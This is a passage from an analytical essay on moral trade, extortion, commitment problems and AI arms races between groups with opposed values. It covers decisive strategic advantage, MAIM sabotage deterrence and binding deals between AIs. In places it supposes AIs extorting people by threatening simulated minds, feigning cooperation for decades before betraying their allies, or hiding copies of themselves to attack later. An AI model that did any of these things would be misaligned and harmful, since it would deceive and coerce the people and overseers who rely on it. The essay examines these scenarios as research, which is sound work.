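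The country could try bargaining with the valley. Suppose the elders would agree to stop all marriages before eighteen for anything over $2 million a year, which they would spend on their temples, and the country would pay up to $10 million. Any price in between would leave both better off by their own values, without either side changing its mind about marriage or the country sending in the police. At $5 million, the elders would gain the equivalent of $3 million a year and the country the equivalent of $5 million.

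This deal is possible because the country's meddling preference gives the elders something to sell. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, treats such preferences as the defining feature of moral trade. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep a holy day, both gain morally, but Pelc counts this as ordinary trade because neither minds what the other believes. A moral trader would prefer the other side to come to share her values, which would make the trade unnecessary.

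Pelc's examples include real deals in which a group gives up a practice in exchange for resources. In 1987, Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway has also paid into a fund that compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving the rainforest standing. Brazilians value the forest too, so these deals settle a difference in priorities more than a clash of values, and a deal with the elders would be a harder test of bargaining.

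The girls are not parties to that deal. It would help them, but it would also pay the elders to stop doing something they had no right to do. Britain did much the same when it compensated slave owners. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should never profit will object, and the objection has some merit, but it has to be weighed against what the girls would go through while everyone waited for a better option. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade is only sure to be an improvement in the view of those who make it. Other people may think it makes the world worse.

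Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle. The country needs to know that the elders are keeping their side of the bargain, which is difficult if weddings take place in private. Inspections would help, as would a deposit that the elders forfeit if they are caught cheating. He points out that a group with a rigid rule against breaking promises makes a better trading partner than a consequentialist, who may think it right to cheat if nobody will find out.

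The country also needs to know that it is paying for a real change. If the elders were about to raise the marriage age anyway, it gets nothing for its $5 million. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, and he thinks contracts can do little about it, since no inspector can check what the elders would have done without the deal. The problem gets worse as the deal runs on, and after twenty years even the elders might not know whether they would have raised the age without it.

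Payments could also encourage the practice. Ord mentions that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, because he expects people to stop making offers if they come to believe the offers do more harm than good. That seems too optimistic, because a buyer may reasonably want to help the girls in front of her even if each payment makes it a little more likely that some other sect will take up forced marriage. Many families and governments pay ransoms despite the same problem.

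### When there is much to gain

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt whether moral views will converge, and they put most of their hope for a very good future in trade between people who still disagree. They think the gains from trade could be anywhere from close to nothing to enormous, depending on what each side wants.

The gains from bargaining are largest when the parties want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, and a minority of utilitarians want to fill as much of the universe as possible with happiness. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups might also differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept.

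Two groups with opposed values can also gain a lot if the same resources can serve both views. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like these resource-compatible.

Groups gain much less from bargaining if each wants all the resources for its own purpose and values every additional galaxy as much as the last. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who both want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

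The table below illustrates these cases with invented numbers. There are 100 galaxies, and two groups each start with half of every galaxy. The percentages show how much of its best possible outcome each group achieves.

| What the groups want | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| One cares only about the Milky Way, the other about all galaxies equally | 50% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
| Both want everything, but a shared use is 80% as good as each group's favourite | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% |
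| Both want everything, and no use suits both | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Each loses as much from the other's use as it gains from its own, but both see some value in a neutral use | 0% and 0% | 20% and 20%, if the neutral use is a fifth as good |

The last row resembles a dispute between groups that abhor each other. They can still gain by giving up some of what they want, provided both value something else. Pelc worries that political polarisation is making this harder. If people's views on religion, the environment and vaccines all line up with their party, opponents have fewer neutral things to trade.

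Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI might make trade much easier. It could make contracts practically unbreakable, and people could leave the search for good deals to enormous numbers of AI negotiators. But a group needs something to trade with. If very few people hold power, many moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. And if a majority can ban whatever it doesn't value, the majority has no reason to buy out a minority that cares intensely about what would be banned.

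### Threats

The ability to make deals also makes extortion possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, she will use the resources for something he thinks worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

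In an ordinary moral trade, Bob pays Alice to give up something she wanted to do anyway, whereas in extortion she plans something cruel only because he would hate it. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the elders ask for $5 million a year to stop child marriage, the country may not know whether they would have married the girls off anyway or have revived a dying custom to get the money. Because of this problem of counterfactual trust, buyers may waste their money and may also be paying people to invent new abuses.

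Caring more about victims makes someone easier to extort with threats to harm them. An AI could extort such a person by threatening simulated minds, as Sotala and Gloor feared. A group that didn't care about suffering would be much harder to extort this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

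Threats that people do carry out could be worse. Suppose a future puts 99% of its resources to good uses and 1% into fulfilling threats. Someone who thinks that a unit of resources spent on torment does a hundred times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good would count this future as 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. Under the same assumptions, a future with no trade and no threats could be far better, even if it wasted half its resources.

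The country could announce in advance that it will never pay anyone who makes threats. This removes the incentive to make them if the other side believes it, but the country would have to be willing to let the elders carry out their threat. It would also need some way to tell a threat from an honest offer. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to one or that it would last. They say they have not looked deeply into the subject and that little has been published on it, partly for fear that discussing threats will encourage more of them. They still recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.

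### Offering money for something sacred

In the examples so far, the elders will at least consider a price. But many people refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred, and an offer may make them angrier.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, tested responses to hypothetical peace deals among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of several versions of a deal. In the basic version, the person's own side gave up something many of its members held sacred, such as land (for settlers) or the right of return (for refugees). Another version added a material benefit, which for the settlers was $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In a third version, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

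The researchers counted people as absolutists if they thought their side should never make the concession, however great the benefit. Among the settlers, 46% took this position about land, and more than 80% of the refugees took it about the right of return. Absolutists reacted with more anger and more support for violence when a material benefit was added to the basic deal. People who were not absolutists didn't react this way. The absolutists' opposition was less violent when the other side made a painful concession of its own.

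This is a problem for a bargaining model in which adding money to an offer can only make it more attractive. In the study, the money seems to have changed what the offer meant. A settler who might have seen the basic deal as a tragic sacrifice for peace could see the deal with money added as a bribe to betray his people. The deals were hypothetical, and angry answers to an interviewer don't show what anyone would do if their leaders signed a treaty. But the participants were living in the conflict and had much more at stake than most experimental subjects. The country should at least be careful about opening negotiations with the elders by offering money. It might do better to begin with a sacrifice of its own that the elders can respect.

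### Deals between political opponents

Pelc's draft reports two survey experiments on moral trade among Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiments follow another of Ord's examples, in which a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign. Because the donations would largely cancel out, the two donors agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

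In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to a cause on their own side and that someone else was about to give $100 to the opposing side. In this scenario, a friend suggested that both donors instead give their money to a children's hospital, an animal shelter or an environmental group, whichever the participant chose. Pelc randomly assigned participants to a deal about party politics or one about abortion. Of those offered the party politics deal, 86.2% accepted, compared with 73% of those offered the abortion deal.

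Participants also chose their main reason for hesitating.

| Main concern | Party politics | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Even on abortion, more people worried about Taylor cheating than about betraying their own beliefs. But worry about betraying their beliefs was three times as common on abortion as in party politics, which fits the idea that some issues are more sacred than others.

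Pelc also tested whether people would like the deal more after reading about how members of Congress trade votes, but they liked it less. The effect was strongest among people whose moral reasoning relied more on duties than on consequences, and it did not appear among those who leaned towards consequences. The comparison may have made a friendly arrangement look like political horse-trading.

People with stronger views were less willing to trade, as Pelc had predicted. His model can explain this, although not quite in the way he suggests. Let γ be how much a partisan values each dollar for her own side, and α how much she values each dollar for the charity. Suppose she dislikes each dollar for the other side as much as she values one for her own. If both give to their parties, the effects cancel and she gets 0. If both keep the deal, she gets 200α. This gain doesn't depend on γ, so an extreme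 partisan has just as much reason to want the deal as a moderate one. But if she cheats while Taylor keeps the deal, she gets 100γ + 100α, and if Taylor cheats while she keeps it, she gets 100α − 100γ. With γ = 1 and α = 0.3, she gets 60 if both keep the deal, 130 if only she cheats, and −70 if only Taylor cheats. A partisan with stronger views therefore has more to lose if Taylor cheats, and Taylor has more reason to suspect her.

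The second experiment, with 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans, ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the election, when Pelc expected partisan feelings to be strongest. It also varied whether the opponent was a moderate or a committed partisan. People were no more willing to trade with a committed partisan, even though in theory that opponent's donation is more worth stopping. Pelc suspects that they disliked dealing with someone so committed to the other side. He nevertheless reports in *Moral Trade Under Polarization* that large majorities favoured moral trade across the two studies, and adds that taking part may itself make people more tolerant of their opponents.

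These results look much more encouraging than those from Israel and the Palestinian territories, but the deals were very different. Pelc's participants risked an imaginary $100, not a homeland, and could go on supporting their cause the next day. His deal also required the same sacrifice from each side, and Ginges and his colleagues found that absolutists responded better when the other side gave something up too. So the studies may be compatible. People seem more willing to accept matching sacrifices than payment for a one-sided sacrifice, although a direct test would have to compare both kinds of offer among the same people.

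Evidence from real trades is scarce. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people find partners in other states to swap votes with. A site called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but never made a trade. Ord presumed that legal doubts had stopped it, while Pelc reports that it lacked the money to launch.

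### Cooperating with people one can never meet

All of these deals require the parties to communicate, or at least to affect each other. The elders on a planet in a galaxy that no ship can reach can't offer us anything or threaten us. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we may have a reason to cooperate even with beings like them.

He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $5 if everyone defects and $38 if everyone cooperates.

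Suppose the players know they all think about such problems in very similar ways. If one of them concludes that she should cooperate, the others have probably concluded the same. Her choice is evidence about what they will choose, though it doesn't cause their choices. If the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by *d* when she does, she should expect to gain $38*d* from them. That is more than the $5 she gives up if *d* is above about 13%. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

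Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a universe so large that it contains many civilisations that will never meet. Some of their members probably think about these problems much as we do but value different things. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a flourishing society with art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant beings who value such a society. Elsewhere, an art lover may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little art. If they reason alike, the first person has grounds to expect that when she promotes art, the art lover will reduce suffering. Oesterheld concludes that such people should all give weight to one another's values, and ideally should all pursue the same weighted combination of them.

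The argument depends mainly on treating a correlation between decisions as a reason to act. Many decision theorists reject this. They would say that the distant art lover has made or will make her choice regardless of what we do, so helping her can only leave us worse off. On this view, the player in Hofstadter's game should defect even against an exact copy of herself. Even if a correlation does count, it has to be strong enough. Two civilisations might agree about decision theory and still make different choices, because one is poorer or more frightened, or has never thought about the question.

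We would also have to guess what distant beings value, and they would have to care about what happens here. Oesterheld thinks the reasoning matters much less between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another's behaviour than their own choices provide. The country can watch what the elders do, so it doesn't need to infer it from what it would do in their place.

If the argument works, even a civilisation that fears no one has a selfish reason to be generous to other value systems. But the argument supports generosity only towards the values of beings who reason in this way. An unreachable civilisation of superrational Babyeaters could have a claim on our help, while their children would count only to the extent that we, or others who cooperate like this, already care about them.

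## Whether winner-takes-all technology rules out coexistence

Suppose the country and the valley are about equally strong, and they sign a treaty that both prefer to war. Ten years later, one of them builds a machine that can disarm the other in an afternoon. The weaker side can no longer make the stronger side keep the treaty, and both could have foreseen this when they signed.

Some people conclude that groups with opposed values can't live side by side once such a technology is in sight. Their argument goes roughly like this:

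1. Some technology will give whoever gets it first a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
2. The holder will be able to break any promise it made earlier, and will gain by doing so.
3. So no promise that either side makes beforehand can reassure the other.
4. So each side must get the technology first or stop the other from getting it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed most to the AI version of this argument. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggested that a group with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book, for advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Yudkowsky (2008) wrote about a first-mover effect, in which the future of life from Earth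 depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence.

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage is hard to meet. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A country that could destroy its rivals but couldn't stop them from destroying it in return would not qualify.

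Others apply the argument to states. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about gaining "robust military superiority" and offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that support a democratic coalition. This plan relies partly on bargaining, so other countries have to believe that the coalition will keep sharing after it no longer needs them.

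People who want their side to win usually think its values are better, but speed and strength decide who wins a race. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sees no reason to expect people who are right about morality to do better than others when force decides the outcome. Step 4 therefore gives the valley's elders as strong a reason to race as it gives the country.

### Why a promise may not be enough

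Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. People often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again, but here the victim would be dead and couldn't retaliate.

The gunslingers fear an attack, but Fearon thinks a different fear has mattered more in history. A side that is losing power may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, even if it never invaded Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in making it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though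 he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

This simple example adapts ideas from Fearon and from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose A and B divide one unit of something valuable in each of *N* periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. A would win a war in the first period with probability *p*, but after that B's new technology lowers A's chance to *q*.

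If A attacks now, it can expect *Np*. If it waits, the most B can offer is the whole of the first unit. After that, B will concede only what A could get by fighting, which is *q* per period. So A attacks now when

*Np* > 1 + (*N* − 1)*q*.

| Periods | A's chance now | A's chance later | Value of attacking now | Most A can get by waiting | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 | Attacks |
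| 2 | 60% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | Waits |
| 100 | 60% | 58% | 60 | 58.42 | Attacks |

In the last row, A goes to war over a fall of two percentage points, because the worse terms would last for 99 periods. This can happen even if the two sides understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. If fighting does any damage, both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war. But A knows that B, once stronger, would gain by offering it only 58%.

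### What the example assumes

Real wars do damage, which the example leaves out. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything from then on. In the last row, A would still attack, because it could expect 48 from fighting and about 46.9 from waiting. This assumes that B makes the demands, as the rising side does in Fearon's model, and keeps all the gains from peace. In Powell's model, the declining side makes the offers and keeps those gains. If both sides are patient and war destroys a fifth of the total, A then attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 58% would no longer lead to war, but a fall from 60% to 10% still would. So small shifts in power are dangerous only if the rising side takes nearly all the gains from peace.

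The example also assumes that B will press its advantage over A as far as it can. *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, lists his reasons the holder of a decisive advantage might not use it. The holder may already have most of what it wants, follow rules that forbid conquest, or doubt that a takeover would work. People plotting to seize power also have to worry that a smaller group of insiders will overthrow them.

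The notes give the United States after the Second World War as an example. It alone had nuclear weapons, but the moral, economic, political and human costs of conquering the world were too high. The United States probably couldn't have done it anyway, since it had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. We therefore can't learn much from the episode about how a holder of complete control would behave. But it is evidence against the idea that a fading advantage always leads to war. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb, and some commentators urged them to strike first, but they didn't.

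An AI might show less restraint than people. Dialogue Review reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain people would not apply to artificial systems. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but someone could build an AI that would. An AI made up of identical copies might also have little fear of a coup.

A rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets in this way an old practice in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. If the country shared its machine with the valley as soon as it was finished, the balance of power would hardly change. But many citizens would hate to arm people who beat runaway girls, so such a deal is hardest to reach between groups that abhor each other.

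Finally, A knows that it is falling behind. Suppose instead that each side has an even chance of getting the technology and an even chance of winning a war today. Each can expect half of everything by waiting and no more than that by fighting, so neither has a reason to attack. If B's chance of getting the technology then rises to 70%, A can expect only 30% of everything by waiting. It may now attack unless its losses from the war would exceed 20% of everything. Both sides should therefore negotiate while they don't know who is ahead, because a guarantee for the loser then protects them both.

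### Why the pace of change matters

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause peaceful bargaining to fail, and the 100-period example can show why speed matters. Suppose A's chance of winning starts at 60% and falls by 0.4 percentage points after every period. By the last period, it is about 20%, a far bigger decline than the two points that led to war before. But now A never does better by attacking, because each loss is small enough for B to make up for it out of the unit they are dividing at the time. B has to give A almost the whole unit at first, and gradually less as A weakens.

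Gradual change leaves rivals time to compensate one another, which gives people who want slower AI development an argument beyond having more time for safety research. But a pause followed by a sudden jump would not help in this way. If A's chance of winning stayed at 60% for 80 periods and then dropped to 10%, A would attack in the eightieth period, when it could expect 12.6 from fighting and at most 3 from waiting.

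Concessions can also speed up the shift in power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands near Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell, drawing on other work by Fearon, shows that a series of concessions doesn't have to end in war if each one alters the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession alters it a lot, such as giving up a mountain pass. Handing over the most advanced chips, or the design of a leading AI system, might be a concession of this kind.

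Rivals also need to know whether the other side is keeping to an agreed pace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can reveal a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, especially if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Better information would make it easier to agree on terms, but it could also show a country that it is losing. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Such talks can reduce misunderstandings, but a pace limit also needs inspections and some penalty for exceeding it.

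### Races in which everyone cuts corners

A side can also respond to a race by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

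A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, because it replaces a rival's success. But the team's AI is also more likely to fail if it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, and this happens at

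*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1.

The researchers also work out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
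| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. The teams are also safer when they know less about how capable each team is, which the researchers found surprising. When everyone knows all the capabilities, a leader with a close rival takes big risks to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With many competitors, the winner is then likely to be a very capable team, and very capable teams take fewer risks.

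The model represents opposed values as enmity, *e*. Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases where *e* is above 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but these cases matter most for groups that hate each other. Extending the first formula to two teams with *e* = 2 gives a 75% chance of disaster.

In the model, guaranteeing the losing team a share of the gains could also reduce the risk. If the loser gets a share *g* of what it would have gained by winning, then *e* = 1 − *g*. In a two-team race where neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, guaranteeing the loser half would reduce the risk from 50% to zero. But the guarantee works only if the teams believe it, so the commitment problem applies here too.

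The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that less caution always means more speed, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that teams can't attack each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower their enmity by sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Merging would also leave fewer teams in the race. Teams that coordinated this well might agree to take more precautions than the formulas predict.

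### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain dominance, its rivals sabotage its AI project. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on the computers that train the AI, and then openly attack power plants or data centres.

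Hendrycks and his co-authors think states can already attack a rival's AI projects. They want to make the standoff more stable by clarifying what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* connects their argument to Fearon's. Other countries might be glad for a rival to have superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the benefits. Without a guarantee, they would have to rely on its goodwill, and they might prefer to attack. The essay gives a more than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence on its own would gain a decisive advantage, but it offers no calculation.

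Sabotage has one clear advantage over war. A country that can delay a rival's project for a year may not need to invade. But the threat has to be very reliable. Let *G* be what a state would gain from dominance, *L* what it would lose if sabotage succeeded, and *m* the chance that sabotage succeeds. The threat deters the state only if

*m* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a state would lose data centres worth a tenth of what it hopes to gain from dominance, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. In a nuclear standoff, a state might lose ten times what it hoped to gain, so even a 10% chance of retaliation would deter it. Wrecked computers are much easier to replace than cities, which weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

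Peter Wildeford, a critic of the proposal, doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that rivals could detect a bid for dominance in time and reliably stop it. Another critic, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer red lines. An attempt at dominance can be harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion because it may look much like ordinary AI research until it is too late.

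Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked in the past without precise red lines or perfect information. Repeated sabotage would also improve the odds, since four independent attempts with a 50% chance each have about a 94% chance of at least one success. But each attempt also gives the victim another occasion to retaliate. A state that expects sabotage will probably hide its computers or move them underground, which makes its rivals more suspicious. Sabotage could still give states time to reach an agreement, and it would be safest against projects that are easy to see.

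### How long a lead lasts

A short lead is decisive only if its holder can turn it into control before others catch up. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not come to dominate the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about three months.

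These figures are limited evidence about a decisive advantage. They compare only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have something better that it hasn't released. Followers also learn from the leader's publications and products, so they might fall further behind if the leader became more secretive.

The same lead in months can also matter more as progress speeds up. If a useful capability doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *T* months ahead has 2^(*T*/*D*) times as much of it as its rival. With a seven-month lead, that is about 1.5 times as much if the capability doubles every year, but 128 times as much if it doubles every month. Steady leads in the past therefore don't rule out a decisive one later.

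*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* mentions that a country with superintelligence might outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Suppose a country starts with 25% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output in about five years and 99% in about 25 years. But if the others copied its technology after seven months and then grew just as fast, its share would rise only to about 28% and stay there.

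The outcome would be different if larger economies grew faster, because a small head start could then become overwhelming. Tom Davidson of Forethought takes this possibility seriously in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leader would have to keep its technology to itself and need little from other countries. Today, for example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Other countries could also refuse to trade with the leader, or attack it before it became too strong. Even a country that produced 99% of the world's goods could lose its cities to missiles from a rival's submarines unless it could stop them.

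### Whether defence can hold

Coexistence is easier if both sides are safer defending than attacking. Fearon distinguishes several meanings of an attacker's advantage. Attacking might take fewer resources than defending, which narrows the range of acceptable deals but doesn't create a commitment problem. New weapons might make total victory and total defeat more likely, which could make cautious states less willing to fight. The commitment problem arises when a side is more likely to win if it strikes first.

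Let *f* be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *h* its chance if B does. With losses from war of *a* for A and *b* for B, a peaceful division can be stable without an enforcer only if

*f* − *h* < *a* + *b*.

If A and B would each lose a tenth of what they are dividing by fighting, they can live peacefully with a first-strike advantage of 15 percentage points. But if A would win 75% of the time by striking first and 50% by striking second, no division is stable. B would have to leave A a share of at least 0.65 to stop it from attacking, but B would attack before letting A have more than 0.6. An invention that improved both sides' defences could restore peace, even if they still hated each other.

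Good defences can be expensive too. Powell mentions that a state may go to war because paying for deterrence forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A cheap defence would therefore help coexistence more than an equally strong one that used up half of each side's income.

Some writers doubt that space would offer a natural defence. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that large settlements beyond Earth would make catastrophic war more likely. For example, technology that can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge into different species with different values, and that no central government could keep the peace over such distances. Each civilisation might then have a reason to strike first.

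Distance helps both the attacker and the defender. If someone 500 light years away launched a projectile at 99% of the speed of light, light from the launch would reach the defenders only about five years before the projectile did. At 90%, they would have about 56 years' warning, provided they noticed the launch. But the attackers would be acting on information that was centuries out of date. By the time the projectile arrived, their target might have spread to a hundred other stars, whose inhabitants could retaliate. Torres's argument is therefore stronger for civilisations that stay on one planet than for those that have spread out. Which side has the advantage also depends on weapons and shields that nobody has built.

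If attackers did have a large advantage, people might prefer a singleton to constant fear. Bostrom lists preventing arms races and a destructive race to colonise space among a singleton's advantages. But a singleton may also make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought essay, gives a hypothetical example in which a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from engineered diseases but makes the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the best version of the future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. With a 5% loss, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

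The essay also suggests delaying irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Such a ban would weaken one reason to race by reducing the reward for getting there first. It would have to be enforced long before ships were too far away to recall.

### Whether AIs could make binding deals

Step 2 of the original argument assumes that the future winner can't bind itself to a promise. But AIs might be able to make binding promises that people can't, because one AI could let another read its code.

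In the comments under Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that one AI can easily send a file to another, but asks how it can prove that the file is the code it is actually running. He also doubts that trust and reputation will work as well among AIs as among people. Few humans could pretend to be cooperative for decades and then betray their allies at the perfect moment, but an AI might be able to. It could also make more copies of itself instead of winning allies.

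Carl Shulman replies that the two AIs can build a third AI together, in full view of each other, and design it to carry out their deal, so they don't have to prove anything about their own code. They then take turns handing over their physical resources to it, a little at a time. The third AI could also examine their secrets to check what they had told each other, without passing the secrets on. Another commenter, Wei Dai, credits this idea to Tim Freeman.

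Handing over resources in small steps limits how much either side can lose by going first. If each step is 1% of a side's resources, a side that gets cheated is only 1% behind. The gradual shift in power was similar, since each loss was small enough for the other side to make up. But the method covers only resources that both sides know about. An AI could hide copies of itself or a secret factory, and attack after its rival had given up its weapons. Both sides must also be able to verify that the third AI will do what they intended and that neither has hidden a flaw in it.

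Humans would have to solve these problems before they could trust AIs with such a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two other possibilities. Reliable lie detectors might show whether leaders intended to keep a treaty, although an honest leader can change her mind or lose office. A country could also build an AI that refused to help it disempower other nations. That would be a strong safeguard if outsiders could verify that the AI would refuse and its owners couldn't retrain it later.

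A jointly built enforcer also needs rules that both sides can accept. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. According to Dialogue Review, the plan failed because Stalin realised that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. A third AI would face the same objection if one side had more influence over its design. The two sides are most likely to agree on equal terms while they are about equally strong, because a side that is far ahead has much less reason to hand over anything.

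## What a group with full control owes to other value systems

Suppose the country finishes its machine first and disarms the valley in an afternoon. It no longer has to fear the elders or anyone else, so most of the practical reasons for tolerating them are gone. It still has to decide what to do next. It could impose its own values everywhere, share its power with other groups, or put off the big decisions until it knows more.

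### Asking what everyone would want

The best-known proposal for what a group with full control should do is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a team of programmers who could give an extremely powerful AI any goal they liked. He thought they should have it work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that. If they gave it their favourite moral principles instead, the AI might hold everyone to a mistake forever.

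A person's volition, in his sense, can differ from what the person decides. Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this wouldn't help him much by handing him box A. CEV applies this idea to far harder questions. The AI would model the people now alive and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

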